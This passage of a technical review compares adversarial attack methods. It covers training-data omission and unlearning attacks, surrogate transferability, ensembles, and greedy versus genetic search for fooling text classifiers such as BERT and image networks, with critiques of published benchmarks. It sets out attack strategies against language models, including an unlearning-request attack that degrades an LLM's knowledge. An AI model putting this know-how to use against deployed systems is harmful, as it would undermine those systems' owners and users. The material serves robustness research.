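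Their theoretical model also contains an extreme case of changes that work only in combination. The victim memorises the label of every group of identical examples and guesses if a group is missing, so deletions have no effect until the last copy in a group is gone. Suppose 400 examples include one group of 12 and two groups of 10, and the attacker may delete 20. Removing both groups of 10 raises the expected error by 2.5 percentage points, whereas removing the group of 12 raises it by only 1.5 points and leaves too few deletions to remove another group. A greedy search that scores single deletions cannot rank them, since every first deletion scores zero. Genetic search would do little better unless some candidate happened to contain a complete group.

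Real deletion requests would give an attacker less freedom than Barash and colleagues assume. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, point out that an attacker may be able to request the deletion of only some examples, and may not know the rest of the training data. Other people's requests would arrive between the attacker's, which could strengthen the attack or spoil it. In their experiments on three image datasets, removing up to 30% of the examples at random and fully retraining the model barely changed its accuracy, so the attacker's choice of examples matters much more than the number.

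Jasiorski and colleagues propose a defence called healing. The developer holds back some spare examples and, whenever someone requests a deletion, trains the model on the spare most similar to the deleted example. This seems well suited to stopping the nearest-point rule, because it would refill the region around the target sample as the attacker cleared it. It may be less effective against a search that removes influential examples from elsewhere. However, healing was designed to protect overall accuracy rather than the classification of a single target sample.

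Some unlearning systems let users change data as well as delete it. The attack in *FedMUA* (2025) targets federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant identifies the examples that most influence the target sample's prediction, then asks the system to replace their features with ones closer to the target's. Because these examples keep a different label from the target's, they pull its prediction towards the wrong class. Changing data gives the attacker more power than deleting it, which can only remove evidence for the correct label.

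Deletion requests can also harm a target they never mention. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes such an attack on language models, in which the attacker has no access to the training data or the weights and sends only legitimate-looking requests. The model's owner carries them out correctly, but doing so degrades the model's knowledge of a different, sensitive subject.

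## Why knowing the victim's configuration helps search

In the white-box omission attacks, the surrogate had the same configuration as the victim. Barash and colleagues also tried surrogates of the same general type but with different settings, and genetic search became much less effective. Against a neural network trained on MNIST digits, the success rate of genetic search fell from 100% to 27% when the surrogate had 8 neurons in each of its two hidden layers and the victim had 16. Against an SVM, it fell from 82% to 15% when the surrogate used a polynomial kernel, which allows a curved boundary, and the victim used a linear one.

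The nearest-point rule needed no surrogate here and succeeded against the MNIST network 45% of the time, compared with 27% for genetic search. If both attacks had 50 runs, the standard error of this 18-point gap is about 9 points, so the rule's lead could be due to chance. Genetic search's fall from 100% to 27% is too large to be due to chance. An attacker who has to guess the network's size may therefore do better by measuring distances without a model. Keeping the configuration secret weakens genetic search but gives a developer no protection against the nearest-point rule.

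The SVM result may arise because a curved boundary generally has different support vectors from a straight one. A search that uses the polynomial surrogate could therefore waste much of its budget on examples that aren't support vectors of the linear victim and have no effect on it.

Barash and colleagues also attacked three large image networks on CIFAR-10, but only with the nearest-point rule. They measured distances between images using numerical features extracted by another network, GoogLeNet. The attack succeeded 15% of the time against MobileNetV2, 14% against VGG11 and 25% against ResNet-18. They compared the average for the first two, 14.5%, with an average of 8.5% in the poisoning benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

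This comparison has several problems. The benchmark lets the attacker alter 25 of the 2,500 training images, while the omission study's square-root budget allows 50 removals. If Barash and colleagues ran 50 attacks on each network, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points. The benchmark's networks also misclassified 20% to 25% of test images after training on so little data. On MNIST, Barash and colleagues chose targets that the victim had classified correctly before the attack, but they describe the CIFAR-10 targets only as randomly selected. If they didn't check the CIFAR-10 targets in the same way, some of the successes could be ordinary errors.

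### Selecting the surrogate's quirks

Greedy and genetic search keep whichever candidates score highest on the surrogate. A candidate may score highly because it would affect almost any classifier trained on the data, or because it exploits a quirk of that surrogate. The score is the same in both cases, so a search through many candidates tends to pick ones that exploit these quirks. The nearest-point rule avoids this because it doesn't select candidates by their scores on a model.

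Even very similar networks have different weaknesses. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compared networks with the same architecture, training process and accuracy but different starting weights, and found that the weaknesses exposed by the same attack were widely scattered across them.

A simple model illustrates how much this could matter, though it isn't fitted to any experiment. Suppose the attacker tries 10,000 independent candidates. Their scores on the surrogate and the victim each follow a standard normal distribution, and the two scores have correlation r. The best candidate scores about 3.85 on the surrogate, but on average only 3.85r on the victim. If the victim changes its label when the score passes 3, the results are:

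| Correlation r | Average score on the victim | Chance that the victim's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1% |

A longer search helps little when the surrogate is poor. With a million candidates, the best surrogate score rises from 3.85 to about 4.86, but at r = 0.2 the average score on the victim rises by only 0.2. If a distance rule reliably finds an attack that scores 2 on the victim, the shorter search does better on average only when r is above 0.52. This matches the omission study, where genetic search did better than the rule with a matching surrogate and worse with a mismatched one.

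The model also shows why an attacker who uses a surrogate should keep searching after the surrogate first outputs the target class. At r = 0.9, a candidate that scores just over 3 on the surrogate has about a 25% chance of passing 3 on the victim, compared with 86% for one that scores 3.85.

In practice, candidates resemble one another, and their scores may not be normally distributed. The correlation may also differ between typical candidates and the extreme ones that a search selects.

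There is some direct evidence that attacks can fit a surrogate too closely. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) attacked a neural network trained to detect malware, then tried the altered samples on a random forest. At one budget, a single-step gradient attack fooled the forest 18.9% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a many-step attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had suggested that the methods best at fooling one image network might transfer worst to others.

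### When the surrogate's gradient points the right way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a similar result for gradient attacks. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and θ the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker moves the input a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then

increase in the victim's loss ≈ ε‖g‖ cos θ.

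An attacker with the victim's weights can follow the victim's gradient g exactly, so cos θ = 1. If the attacker instead follows a surrogate's gradient that has a cosine of 0.3 with g, a step of the same size makes only 30% as much progress. The cosine plays the same role here as r in the selection model.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, using several kinds of classifier and separate training data for the victim and the surrogate. Transfer attacks came closer to the white-box result when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the victim's. But the best surrogate for altering inputs was not always the one most like the victim. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data, because their loss functions were smoother and more stable.

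For attacks on training data, the best surrogates generally matched the victim's complexity, although simple logistic and ridge surrogates also worked well against linear victims. This supports the omission study's finding that a matching configuration helps, but only indirectly, because these attacks added examples to a training set of 500 and were designed to raise the overall error rate.

Attacking a surrogate occasionally worked better than attacking the victim directly. Gradient methods can get stuck at a poor local optimum on an irregular victim, and a smoother surrogate can help the attacker avoid it. The selection model can't reproduce this result, because it assumes that a search on the victim finds the best candidate.

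### The same configuration with a different seed

In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, attackers know the victim network's weights and architecture in the white-box test but neither in the black-box test. One attack, Bullseye Polytope, alters training images so that their internal representations surround that of the target sample. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the same pretrained network as the attacker, but only 8.5% of the time on networks with other architectures. On TinyImageNet, its success rate fell from 100% to 10.5%. Because both the weights and the architecture changed, these results don't show how much of the fall comes from the architecture alone.

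*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests attacks in which the attacker knows the training data, architecture and training scheme, but the victim starts from random weights. Each attack altered 1% of the training data to make the victim classify a CIFAR-10 image of a plane as another class. The study used 100 images and all nine other classes, and trained eight victims for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%. While 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight victims, 17.44% worked on less than 40% of them. Knowing the configuration was usually enough, but for some targets the result depended heavily on the random seed.

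Some difficult targets are predictable. The study trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how consistently they classified each image correctly during training. The attack succeeded on 47.28% of the most consistently classified planes and 93.83% of the least consistently classified ones. The trained networks' final confidence predicted difficulty poorly, since some images they classified with over 99.9% confidence were easy targets.

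Seeds can matter more when the attacker alters the input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a network that Gmail used to identify file types before scanning attachments for malware. They used a greedy search, with gradients to shortlist changes. With ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the network whose weights they had, but only 35% on a network with the same architecture and a different seed. Changing the architecture as well reduced success further. Gmail has since adopted a version with stronger defences.

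Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, found much less transfer. They altered 1,000 MNIST digits in 100 ways each to fool one network, then tried the results on 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights. On average, 2% of these networks gave an altered digit the same wrong label. The figure was 23% in a similar experiment on CIFAR-10.

These low rates partly reflect the choice of attack, which looked for inputs very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. A slightly different boundary can easily leave such an input on the correct side. In contrast, *TREND* (2020) found that the number of altered CIFAR-10 images that transferred between ResNet-18 networks barely varied from seed to seed, at 8,166 ± 104. The choice of optimiser and architecture affected the number more than the seed did. Different images may still have transferred each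 time, so an attacker may be able to predict the overall success rate without knowing whether a particular attack will work.

A difference in random seed between attacker and victim may matter less for attacks on training data than for attacks on inputs. The victim learns from the altered dataset whatever its starting weights, whereas an altered input has to work against weights that are already fixed. This could explain why genetic omission attacks succeeded every time on the MNIST network, even though "white-box" there means only that the attacker has the same configuration as the victim.

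A classifier of a different type can also be easier to fool than a near-copy of the surrogate. Katzir and Elovici's altered digits fooled random forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for networks with the surrogate's exact configuration, where any wrong label counted as success. Demontis and colleagues found a likely reason in their own forests. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's output. Attacks that slightly change nearly every pixel are likely to cross many such thresholds. Forests were much more robust when Demontis and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by changing only a few features.

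### Using several surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's configuration or seed can look for an attack that works on several surrogates. A quirk of one surrogate then has less influence on the result, because the others probably don't share it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with the attack that Shafahi and colleagues designed. The table shows the attack's success rates on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used one surrogate or an ensemble of several architectures.

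| Altered training images | One surrogate, known victim | One surrogate, unseen victims | Ensemble, known victim | Ensemble, unseen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |

The ensemble made the attack somewhat weaker against the known network but much stronger against the others. However, the paper's description of the ensemble doesn't list its architectures. If they included the victims' architectures, part of the improvement came from knowing the configuration.

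Nasr and colleagues also found that training more surrogates with different seeds made their attack much more successful, bringing it close to a direct attack on the victim. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used between 1 and 64 image classifiers as surrogates and tried to make unseen classifiers output a chosen wrong label. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 added about as many percentage points as going from one to two.

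Averaging the surrogates' gradients could fail because, with many surrogates, the gradients pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out. Liu and colleagues avoided this by favouring changes on which the surrogates agreed. Greedy and genetic search could instead rank candidates by their average or lowest score across the surrogates.

The selection model suggests why an ensemble may be only a partial remedy. Suppose the scores on any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.3 because they share one common component, and the rest of each score comes from independent quirks. If the attacker averages the scores of m surrogates, the correlation between this average and the victim's score is

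0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.7/m).

The correlation between the surrogates' average score and the victim's score is 0.30 for one surrogate and 0.48 for eight. It never exceeds 0.55, because averaging removes the surrogates' quirks but doesn't reveal the victim's. If the attacker picks the candidate with the best surrogate average out of 10,000, its score on the victim would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with one surrogate, 1.9 with eight, and at most 2.1 with any number.

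Ensembles also require a lot of computation in omission attacks, because the attacker has to retrain every surrogate for each candidate. With eight surrogates, adaptive greedy removal of 20 examples from 400 would take 62,480 retrainings, or about 17 hours at one second each. A genetic search with 1,200 candidates would take 9,600 retrainings.

### Choosing a surrogate for a targeted attack

Getting an unfamiliar network to give one particular wrong label is still difficult. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used VGG16 as a surrogate to attack networks of other architectures. A plain gradient attack made them give the chosen label 0.2% of the time on average. The paper's own method, which attacks parts of the image as well as the whole, raised this to 10.2%.

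The value of matching the victim's architecture can depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on programs that detect faked images. Success with one depended most on whether the surrogate and victim had the same backbone, the large network at their core, while success with the other was more closely related to shared pretraining and training data. Averaged over all the surrogates, the two attacks succeeded only 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. But both rates were close to their maximum when an attack counted as successful if the altered image from any surrogate fooled the victim. A low success rate with one surrogate is therefore poor evidence that the victim is robust. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a favourable choice of surrogate can also make an attack seem more transferable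 than it is.

The closest match to the victim may not be the best surrogate for crafting adversarial inputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that networks trained to resist attacks were better surrogates than ordinary networks, both within and across architectures. But the most robust defended network may not be the best choice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested ten defended models of widely different robustness and found no consistent relationship between a model's robustness and how well its attacks transferred, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

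According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), targeted attacks transfer better when they change a network's intermediate representations than when they change only its final outputs. Genetic search usually ranks candidates by a final output, the target class's probability. When the attacker is unsure how closely the surrogate matches the victim, it might work better to rank candidates by how closely their intermediate representations resemble those of the target class.

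Some attacks on training data depend much less on the victim's configuration. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that its backdoor attack remained effective when the surrogate and victim had different architectures and optimisers. A backdoor attack trains the victim to respond to a trigger that the attacker later adds to the input, and a conspicuous trigger can be easy for many kinds of network to learn. But an omission attack has no trigger, and has to change how the victim classifies one unaltered sample.

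### Knowing the configuration and knowing the weights

Knowing the victim's configuration helps greedy and genetic search because both depend on a surrogate's scores. It helps a distance rule little, except when the victim is a nearest-neighbour classifier and the attacker needs to know its distance measure. On synthetic data, genetic search with a matching surrogate beat the nearest-point rule by 23 percentage points against a neural network and by 39 against an SVM.

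Decision trees were an exception. The nearest-point rule succeeded against them 90% of the time, five percentage points more than genetic search with a matching surrogate. With 50 runs of each attack, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that knowing the tree's configuration helped. The evidence for greedy search is also indirect, because the omission study's main results include it with a matching surrogate but not with a mismatched one. They therefore don't show how much worse it does when the configuration is wrong.

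Knowing the weights is a different advantage. On a differentiable model, it often favours gradient methods over genetic search, because one gradient estimates the effect of every change at once. Genetic search remains useful where gradients are missing or misleading, and on tabular data, where following a gradient can break the rules that link features.

An attacker who removes training data can't have the victim's final weights, but could use the victim's configuration to train a surrogate and compute gradients through that training run. Knowing the configuration could therefore help a gradient-based omission attack as much as a genetic one, and perhaps make the genetic search unnecessary.

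## Comparing the two methods on text and images

Attacks that alter a text or image need no retraining, so researchers have been able to compare search methods on thousands of inputs.

### Ten searches over the same substitutes

Yoo and colleagues varied only the search method and kept the permitted changes the same. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Both models classified 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film reviews as positive or negative. BERT also classified 1,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

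The substitutes came from a word embedding, WordNet, or HowNet, a database that breaks words into units of meaning. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Each word could change only once. Five pairings of victim and dataset, each tested with three sources of substitutes, made 15 experiments, each with the same ten searches.

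These are some of the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. The last column covers only the reviews that every search attacked successfully.

| Search | Success, embedding | Evaluations, embedding | Success, HowNet | Success, WordNet | Words changed, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (by deletion) | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 54.3% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 63.2% | 3.4% |
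| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 62.1% | 5.1% |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 67.3% | 3.2% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 74.9% | 6.6% |

With the embedding substitutes, genetic search used about six times as many evaluations as adaptive greedy search, succeeded slightly less often and changed more words. The 1.9 percentage point difference in success rate could be due to chance, but greedy search also succeeded more often with the other two sources of substitutes.

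Short texts gave the opposite result. In all nine experiments on film reviews and SNLI, genetic search succeeded more often than adaptive greedy search, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. On Yelp it did so in only one of six experiments, by 0.1 points. Yoo and colleagues conclude that genetic search often does worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed. Their figures support this for speed, since genetic search took 5 to 15 times as many evaluations on the short texts, but which method succeeded more often depended on the length of the text.

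Genetic search probably does worse on long reviews because it picks words at random, and most of the words it picks in its 20 generations matter little. Greedy search finds the important words however long the review is.

An attacker who can run thousands of evaluations could also use beam search. Genetic search beat beam search of width eight in only one of the 15 experiments, tied in two and lost the other 12. Its one win was against the LSTM on film reviews, where it succeeded on 39.0% and beam search on 38.6%, a difference of two reviews out of 500. Genetic search also used more evaluations in 11 of the 15 experiments. On short texts, however, it was never more than 1.2 points behind.

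Particle swarm search, which works with a population, had the highest success rate on Yelp in every experiment, so using a population is not necessarily a weakness. It was also by far the most demanding search. Leaving out one outlier, Yoo and colleagues calculate that it needed 6.3 times as many evaluations as beam search on average to reach a success rate 1.2% higher.

Yoo and colleagues also counted how many attacks each search completed within limits of up to 20,000 evaluations for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranked greedy search did well when the limit was low, but adaptive greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. Genetic and particle swarm search lagged behind. They recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

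### Why earlier papers favoured their own search

Many papers that introduced these searches reported that their own search was the best. Yoo and colleagues found that such papers often also changed the permitted substitutions, so a higher success rate could come from the new search or the new substitutions.

The choice of permitted substitutions can affect the success rate far more than the choice of search. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, replacing the embedding substitutes with HowNet's raised the success rate of adaptive greedy search from 39.5% to 93.2%. With the embedding substitutes, the success rates of all ten searches ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. A paper that used a mediocre search with looser substitutes could therefore easily report a higher success rate than one that used a better search with stricter substitutes.

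TextFooler's developers compared their ranked greedy attack from 2019 with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, but the two attacks used different filters to reject unsuitable texts. Another 2019 paper claimed that its sampling method was better than the same genetic attack, but it placed no limit on how much the meaning could change. Zang and colleagues' particle swarm paper used the same substitutes for every search, but it compared only a few searches.

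The problem persists. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares its genetic attack, GAversary, with two existing attacks. One is BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model, and the other is A2T, which ranks words by gradient. These are the results for BERT on film reviews:

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Evaluations |
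|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary did the most damage, but it also changed the most words and didn't require substitutes to have the same part of speech or a similar meaning. In one review, it turned a "naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" into a "naturally whopping" one. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from genetic search. Running greedy search over GAversary's substitutes would show that.

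### What the gradient added

All ten searches in the Yoo benchmark count any wrong class as a success. This is no different from targeting a specific class for reviews, which have only two classes, but it is different for SNLI, which has three. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which search is best at reaching one chosen class among many.

Nine of the searches use only the model's scores. The tenth, ranked greedy search with the words ordered by gradient, needs the model's weights. For BERT on Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, ranking by gradient reduced the average number of evaluations from 189 to 55 and hardly changed the success rate, which went from 33.7% to 33.2%. With HowNet substitutes, ranking by gradient succeeded 77.6% of the time, compared with 91.9% for ranking by deletion. Yoo and colleagues report that rankings based on scores did at least as well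 as ranking by gradient in 12 of the 15 experiments.

This is a weak test of what an attacker could do with the weights. A benchmark that included HotFlip, which also uses the gradient to choose the substitutes, would be more informative about white-box attacks.

### When almost any substitute works

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, suggest why many searches had such similar scores. They had tried to adapt ZOO, an image attack that estimates gradients from scores, to text. The adaptation improved little on existing searches, so they examined how much there was to search for.

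The benchmark's rules permit few word substitutes. Under its similarity rule, the 65,713 words in the embedding have an average of only 0.72 substitutes each. Words that have any average 2.63, so nearly three-quarters of the vocabulary has none. The rules on part of speech and on similarity between whole texts remove some of these substitutes.

Berger and colleagues then compared the searches with some very crude methods. One goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. Another does the same but keeps going through the text until the label changes or it reaches a limit. A third always tries the permitted substitute farthest from the original word. These are the results for BERT on film reviews, with the benchmark's rules and with no rules beyond a choice among each word's 50 nearest neighbours:

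| Method | Success, with rules | Evaluations, with rules | Success, no rules | Evaluations, no rules | Words changed, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Genetic | 19.4% | 2,659 | 99.6% | 2,579 | 10.3% |
| Random, one try per word | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated tries | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
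| Farthest substitute | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |

Repeated random tries came within a few points of the real searches when the rules applied, and nearly everything worked without the rules, so success rates in either setting are not much use for ranking search methods. Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics are enough and that the benchmark needs harder tasks.

Their table also supports searching over trying changes at random. Without rules, repeated random tries changed 37.5% of the words, while adaptive greedy search changed 9.2%. Greedy search is therefore much better for an attacker who can change only a few words or wants the text to read normally, even if both methods reach the wrong label. Genetic search changed slightly more words than greedy search and took more than twice as many evaluations.

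The two benchmarks also rank the methods differently on film reviews with embedding substitutes. Adaptive greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of reviews in both, while genetic search succeeded on 21.8% in the first and 19.4% in the second. The change in genetic search's result, 12 reviews out of 500, could come from its random choices. Its average number of evaluations also rose from 516 to 2,659, which is too large a change to be due to chance and may reflect a difference in the software. Comparisons between a genetic search and a deterministic one are more reliable when the genetic search is run several times.

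Berger and colleagues' criticism applies less to the WordNet substitutes, which they didn't test. For BERT on film reviews, ranked greedy search with a random word order succeeded on 53.4% of reviews, adaptive greedy search on 59.4%, genetic search on 65.6% and beam search on 65.8%. The choice of search method affects the success rate here, and genetic search had its largest lead over adaptive greedy search in this experiment. But beam search did as well with 303 evaluations as genetic search did with 1,063.

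### Changing the explanation instead of the label

Genetic search has a stronger result in a related problem where the attacker wants to keep the label unchanged. The tool LIME explains a classifier's decision about a text by repeatedly deleting random words, recording how the classifier responds, fitting a simple model to the responses, and listing the words in order of their weight in that model. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) looked for small changes in wording that would alter this list but not the classifier's answer.

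The experiment compared a ranked greedy search with a genetic search that used ten candidates and ten generations. The texts were tweets, averaging 11 words, and patients' descriptions of their symptoms, averaging 29 words. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the old and new lists fell below a threshold. With one of the nine similarity measures and the strictest threshold, greedy search never succeeded on the tweets, while genetic search succeeded 24% of the time.

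Across all the measures, thresholds and datasets, genetic search had the higher success rate in 40 comparisons, greedy search in 14, and they tied in 18. Genetic search's advantage is fairly consistent, but the samples were tiny. Burger and Walter say they selected 20 texts from each dataset. Yet on the tweets, almost all the genetic success rates are multiples of one-seventeenth, while the greedy rates are multiples of one-twentieth, so the two searches may not have attacked exactly the same texts. The 24% probably represents four successes out of 17.

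Genetic search also took about 3.5 times as long as greedy search. The greedy search went through the words in a fixed order, so the study doesn't show whether adaptive greedy or beam search would have matched genetic search given the same extra time.

The genetic search sometimes found less conspicuous changes. In one patient's description, it altered the explanation enough by replacing "really" with "truly", while the greedy search changed "sweating a lot" to "sweating a batches". In another text, the greedy search made the better substitution.

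### Tests on newer language models

BERT dates from 2018, so the benchmark results are mostly of historical interest as measures of how vulnerable language models are. But researchers still use the same attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence against TextFooler and two other attacks of similar age, and notes that the TextAttack library has little support for newer attacks.

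Recent work has tried to reduce the number of evaluations greedy search needs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes greedy word selection as one of the most widely used methods for attacking text classifiers through their scores. An alternative called Binary Select deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half that matters more, and repeats until one word remains. For a 100-word text, that takes about 14 evaluations instead of 100, but it can miss an important word in a half that looks unimportant as a whole. The paper's method divides the text into more than two parts, and the number of parts sets the balance between speed and thoroughness.

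In a new use of genetic search, *OASIS* (2026) chooses which existing text attacks to try and in what order. The fitness of a sequence depends on its success rate and on how much it changes the text. Scoring one sequence requires running all its attacks on 100 texts, so the attacker runs the search once, on a local model, and then reuses the chosen sequence on other victims.

Studies of large language models mostly use other kinds of search. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) prompts the victim model for its confidence and uses the answers to guide word substitutions. It compares this with three other attacks, one of which tells the language model to replace words with synonyms, up to 20 times. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write the altered texts and tests these texts on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks. Neither design isolates the difference between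 greedy and genetic search. Someone would have to repeat the Yoo benchmark on a current model to find out whether its ranking still holds.

### Greedy search one pixel at a time

Images give a search much more room than text with strict rules, because an attacker can slightly change any of thousands of pixels. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) limits the change to each colour value to 4/255 of its full range, a limit on the L∞ norm. Working one pixel at a time, the attack tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering red, green and blue by the full amount. It keeps the best combination if this reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest class.

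One pass over a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries, and one pass over a 224 × 224 image takes 401,408. A budget of 20,000 queries therefore covers every pixel of the small image twice, but only 5% of the pixels in the large one. The order of the pixels matters much more for the large image. Wang and colleagues usually take it from the gradients of a surrogate, but an attacker with the victim's weights can use the victim's gradients. These are the results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the network ResNet-50 as the victim and 20,000 queries per image:

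| Order of the pixels | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| Surrogate's gradients | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Victim's gradients | 86.1% | 7,826 |

Knowing the weights made a large difference here, unlike in the text benchmark. A surrogate with a different architecture provided only a small part of that advantage. On CIFAR-10's small images, every ordering reached 100% success, averaging between 1,510 and 2,220 queries.

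With the surrogate's ordering, the attack succeeded on 84.7% of photographs against the older VGG19 network, but only 37.8% against a more recent vision transformer. More queries helped a great deal, and with 400,000 the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of photographs. Wang and colleagues also tried it on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, with 400 queries per image and no limit on how far each pixel could change. It lowered both services' confidence in the correct label, sometimes to zero, but these are individual examples, not a measured success rate.

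All these success rates count any wrong label as a success. The method can target a chosen class, but the paper gives no success rate for targeted attacks. Its comparisons with other attacks are reasonably fair because they use the same noise limit and at most 20,000 queries. The best of the other attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 42.2% of the time. The paper tests no genetic attack and doesn't run Square Attack separately, so it offers no evidence on how greedy search compares with genetic search.

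Wang and colleagues also suggest that repeated passes bring the attack close to the best possible one. A later pass can revise an earlier pixel, which ordinary greedy search can't do. But the attack accepts only single-pixel changes that help, so it stops improving when none remain, even if changing two pixels together would help.

For an attacker who has the weights, a gradient attack is faster than greedy search. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes gradient methods, fooled ResNet-50 every time in an average of 2.6 seconds per photograph. GreedyPixel with the victim's gradients and unlimited queries also succeeded every time, but took 23.2 seconds. Its changes were harder to see, though. In a test with 30 volunteers, 49 of GreedyPixel's 50 altered ImageNet photographs passed as unaltered, compared with 38 of 50 for AutoAttack.

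### Evolutionary search with a few pixels

Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, limit how many pixels change (the L0 norm) instead of how much each one changes. Their evolutionary attack may alter 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, or 150 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, and can push each colour value to its minimum or maximum. It ranks candidates that fool the network above those that don't, then ranks successful candidates by smallest overall change and unsuccessful ones by lowest loss.

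For targeted attacks, Williams and Li gave each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images five target classes and allowed 1,000 queries per attack. The attack produced the chosen class 86.5% of the time on an ordinary network, and 44.2% and 39.1% of the time on two networks trained to resist attacks. When any wrong label counted as a success, the rates were 91.5%, 84.4% and 76.9%. The captions of the two results tables appear to be swapped in places, so these figures follow the only reading that fits the paper's discussion. On ImageNet, they report only attacks that accept any wrong label. With 5,000 queries, these succeeded about 98% of the time on two ordinary networks.

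The paper compares the attack with GreedyFool, a white-box attack that uses gradients to add pixels greedily and then removes the unnecessary ones. GreedyFool reached the chosen class only 36.9% of the time on the ordinary network and 2.4% and 1.5% on the two resistant networks. The evolutionary attack succeeded far more often, but this doesn't settle which search method is better, because the two attacks were solving different problems. GreedyFool changed about 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels by tiny amounts, while the evolutionary attack changed about 19 pixels by large amounts. On the first resistant network, the total size of the change (its L2 norm) averaged 0.10 for GreedyFool and 11.92 for the evolutionary attack. GreedyFool would probably have done much better with larger steps.

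The same paper's comparison with Sparse-RS, a random search, is fairer because Williams and Li adapted it to use the same pixel limit, colour values, number of queries and rule for comparing candidates as the evolutionary attack. On the ordinary network, Sparse-RS reached the chosen class 84.4% of the time, only 2.1 percentage points less than the evolutionary attack, and needed about 22 pixels instead of 19.

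The evolutionary attack also may not depend on anything distinctive about genetic search. Its population contains only two candidates, and removing crossover made no difference to the results. Its success therefore comes mostly from mutation and the rule for keeping candidates, much as in random search.

### Evolutionary search against a gradient attack

Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, ran an evolutionary attack and a white-box gradient attack on ten ImageNet networks. Each attack had a chosen target class and a noise limit of 8/255 per colour value. The gradient attack, the basic iterative method, took five steps, each changing every pixel slightly in the direction that favoured the target class. The evolutionary attack used only the target class's probability and could run for up to 103,000 generations.

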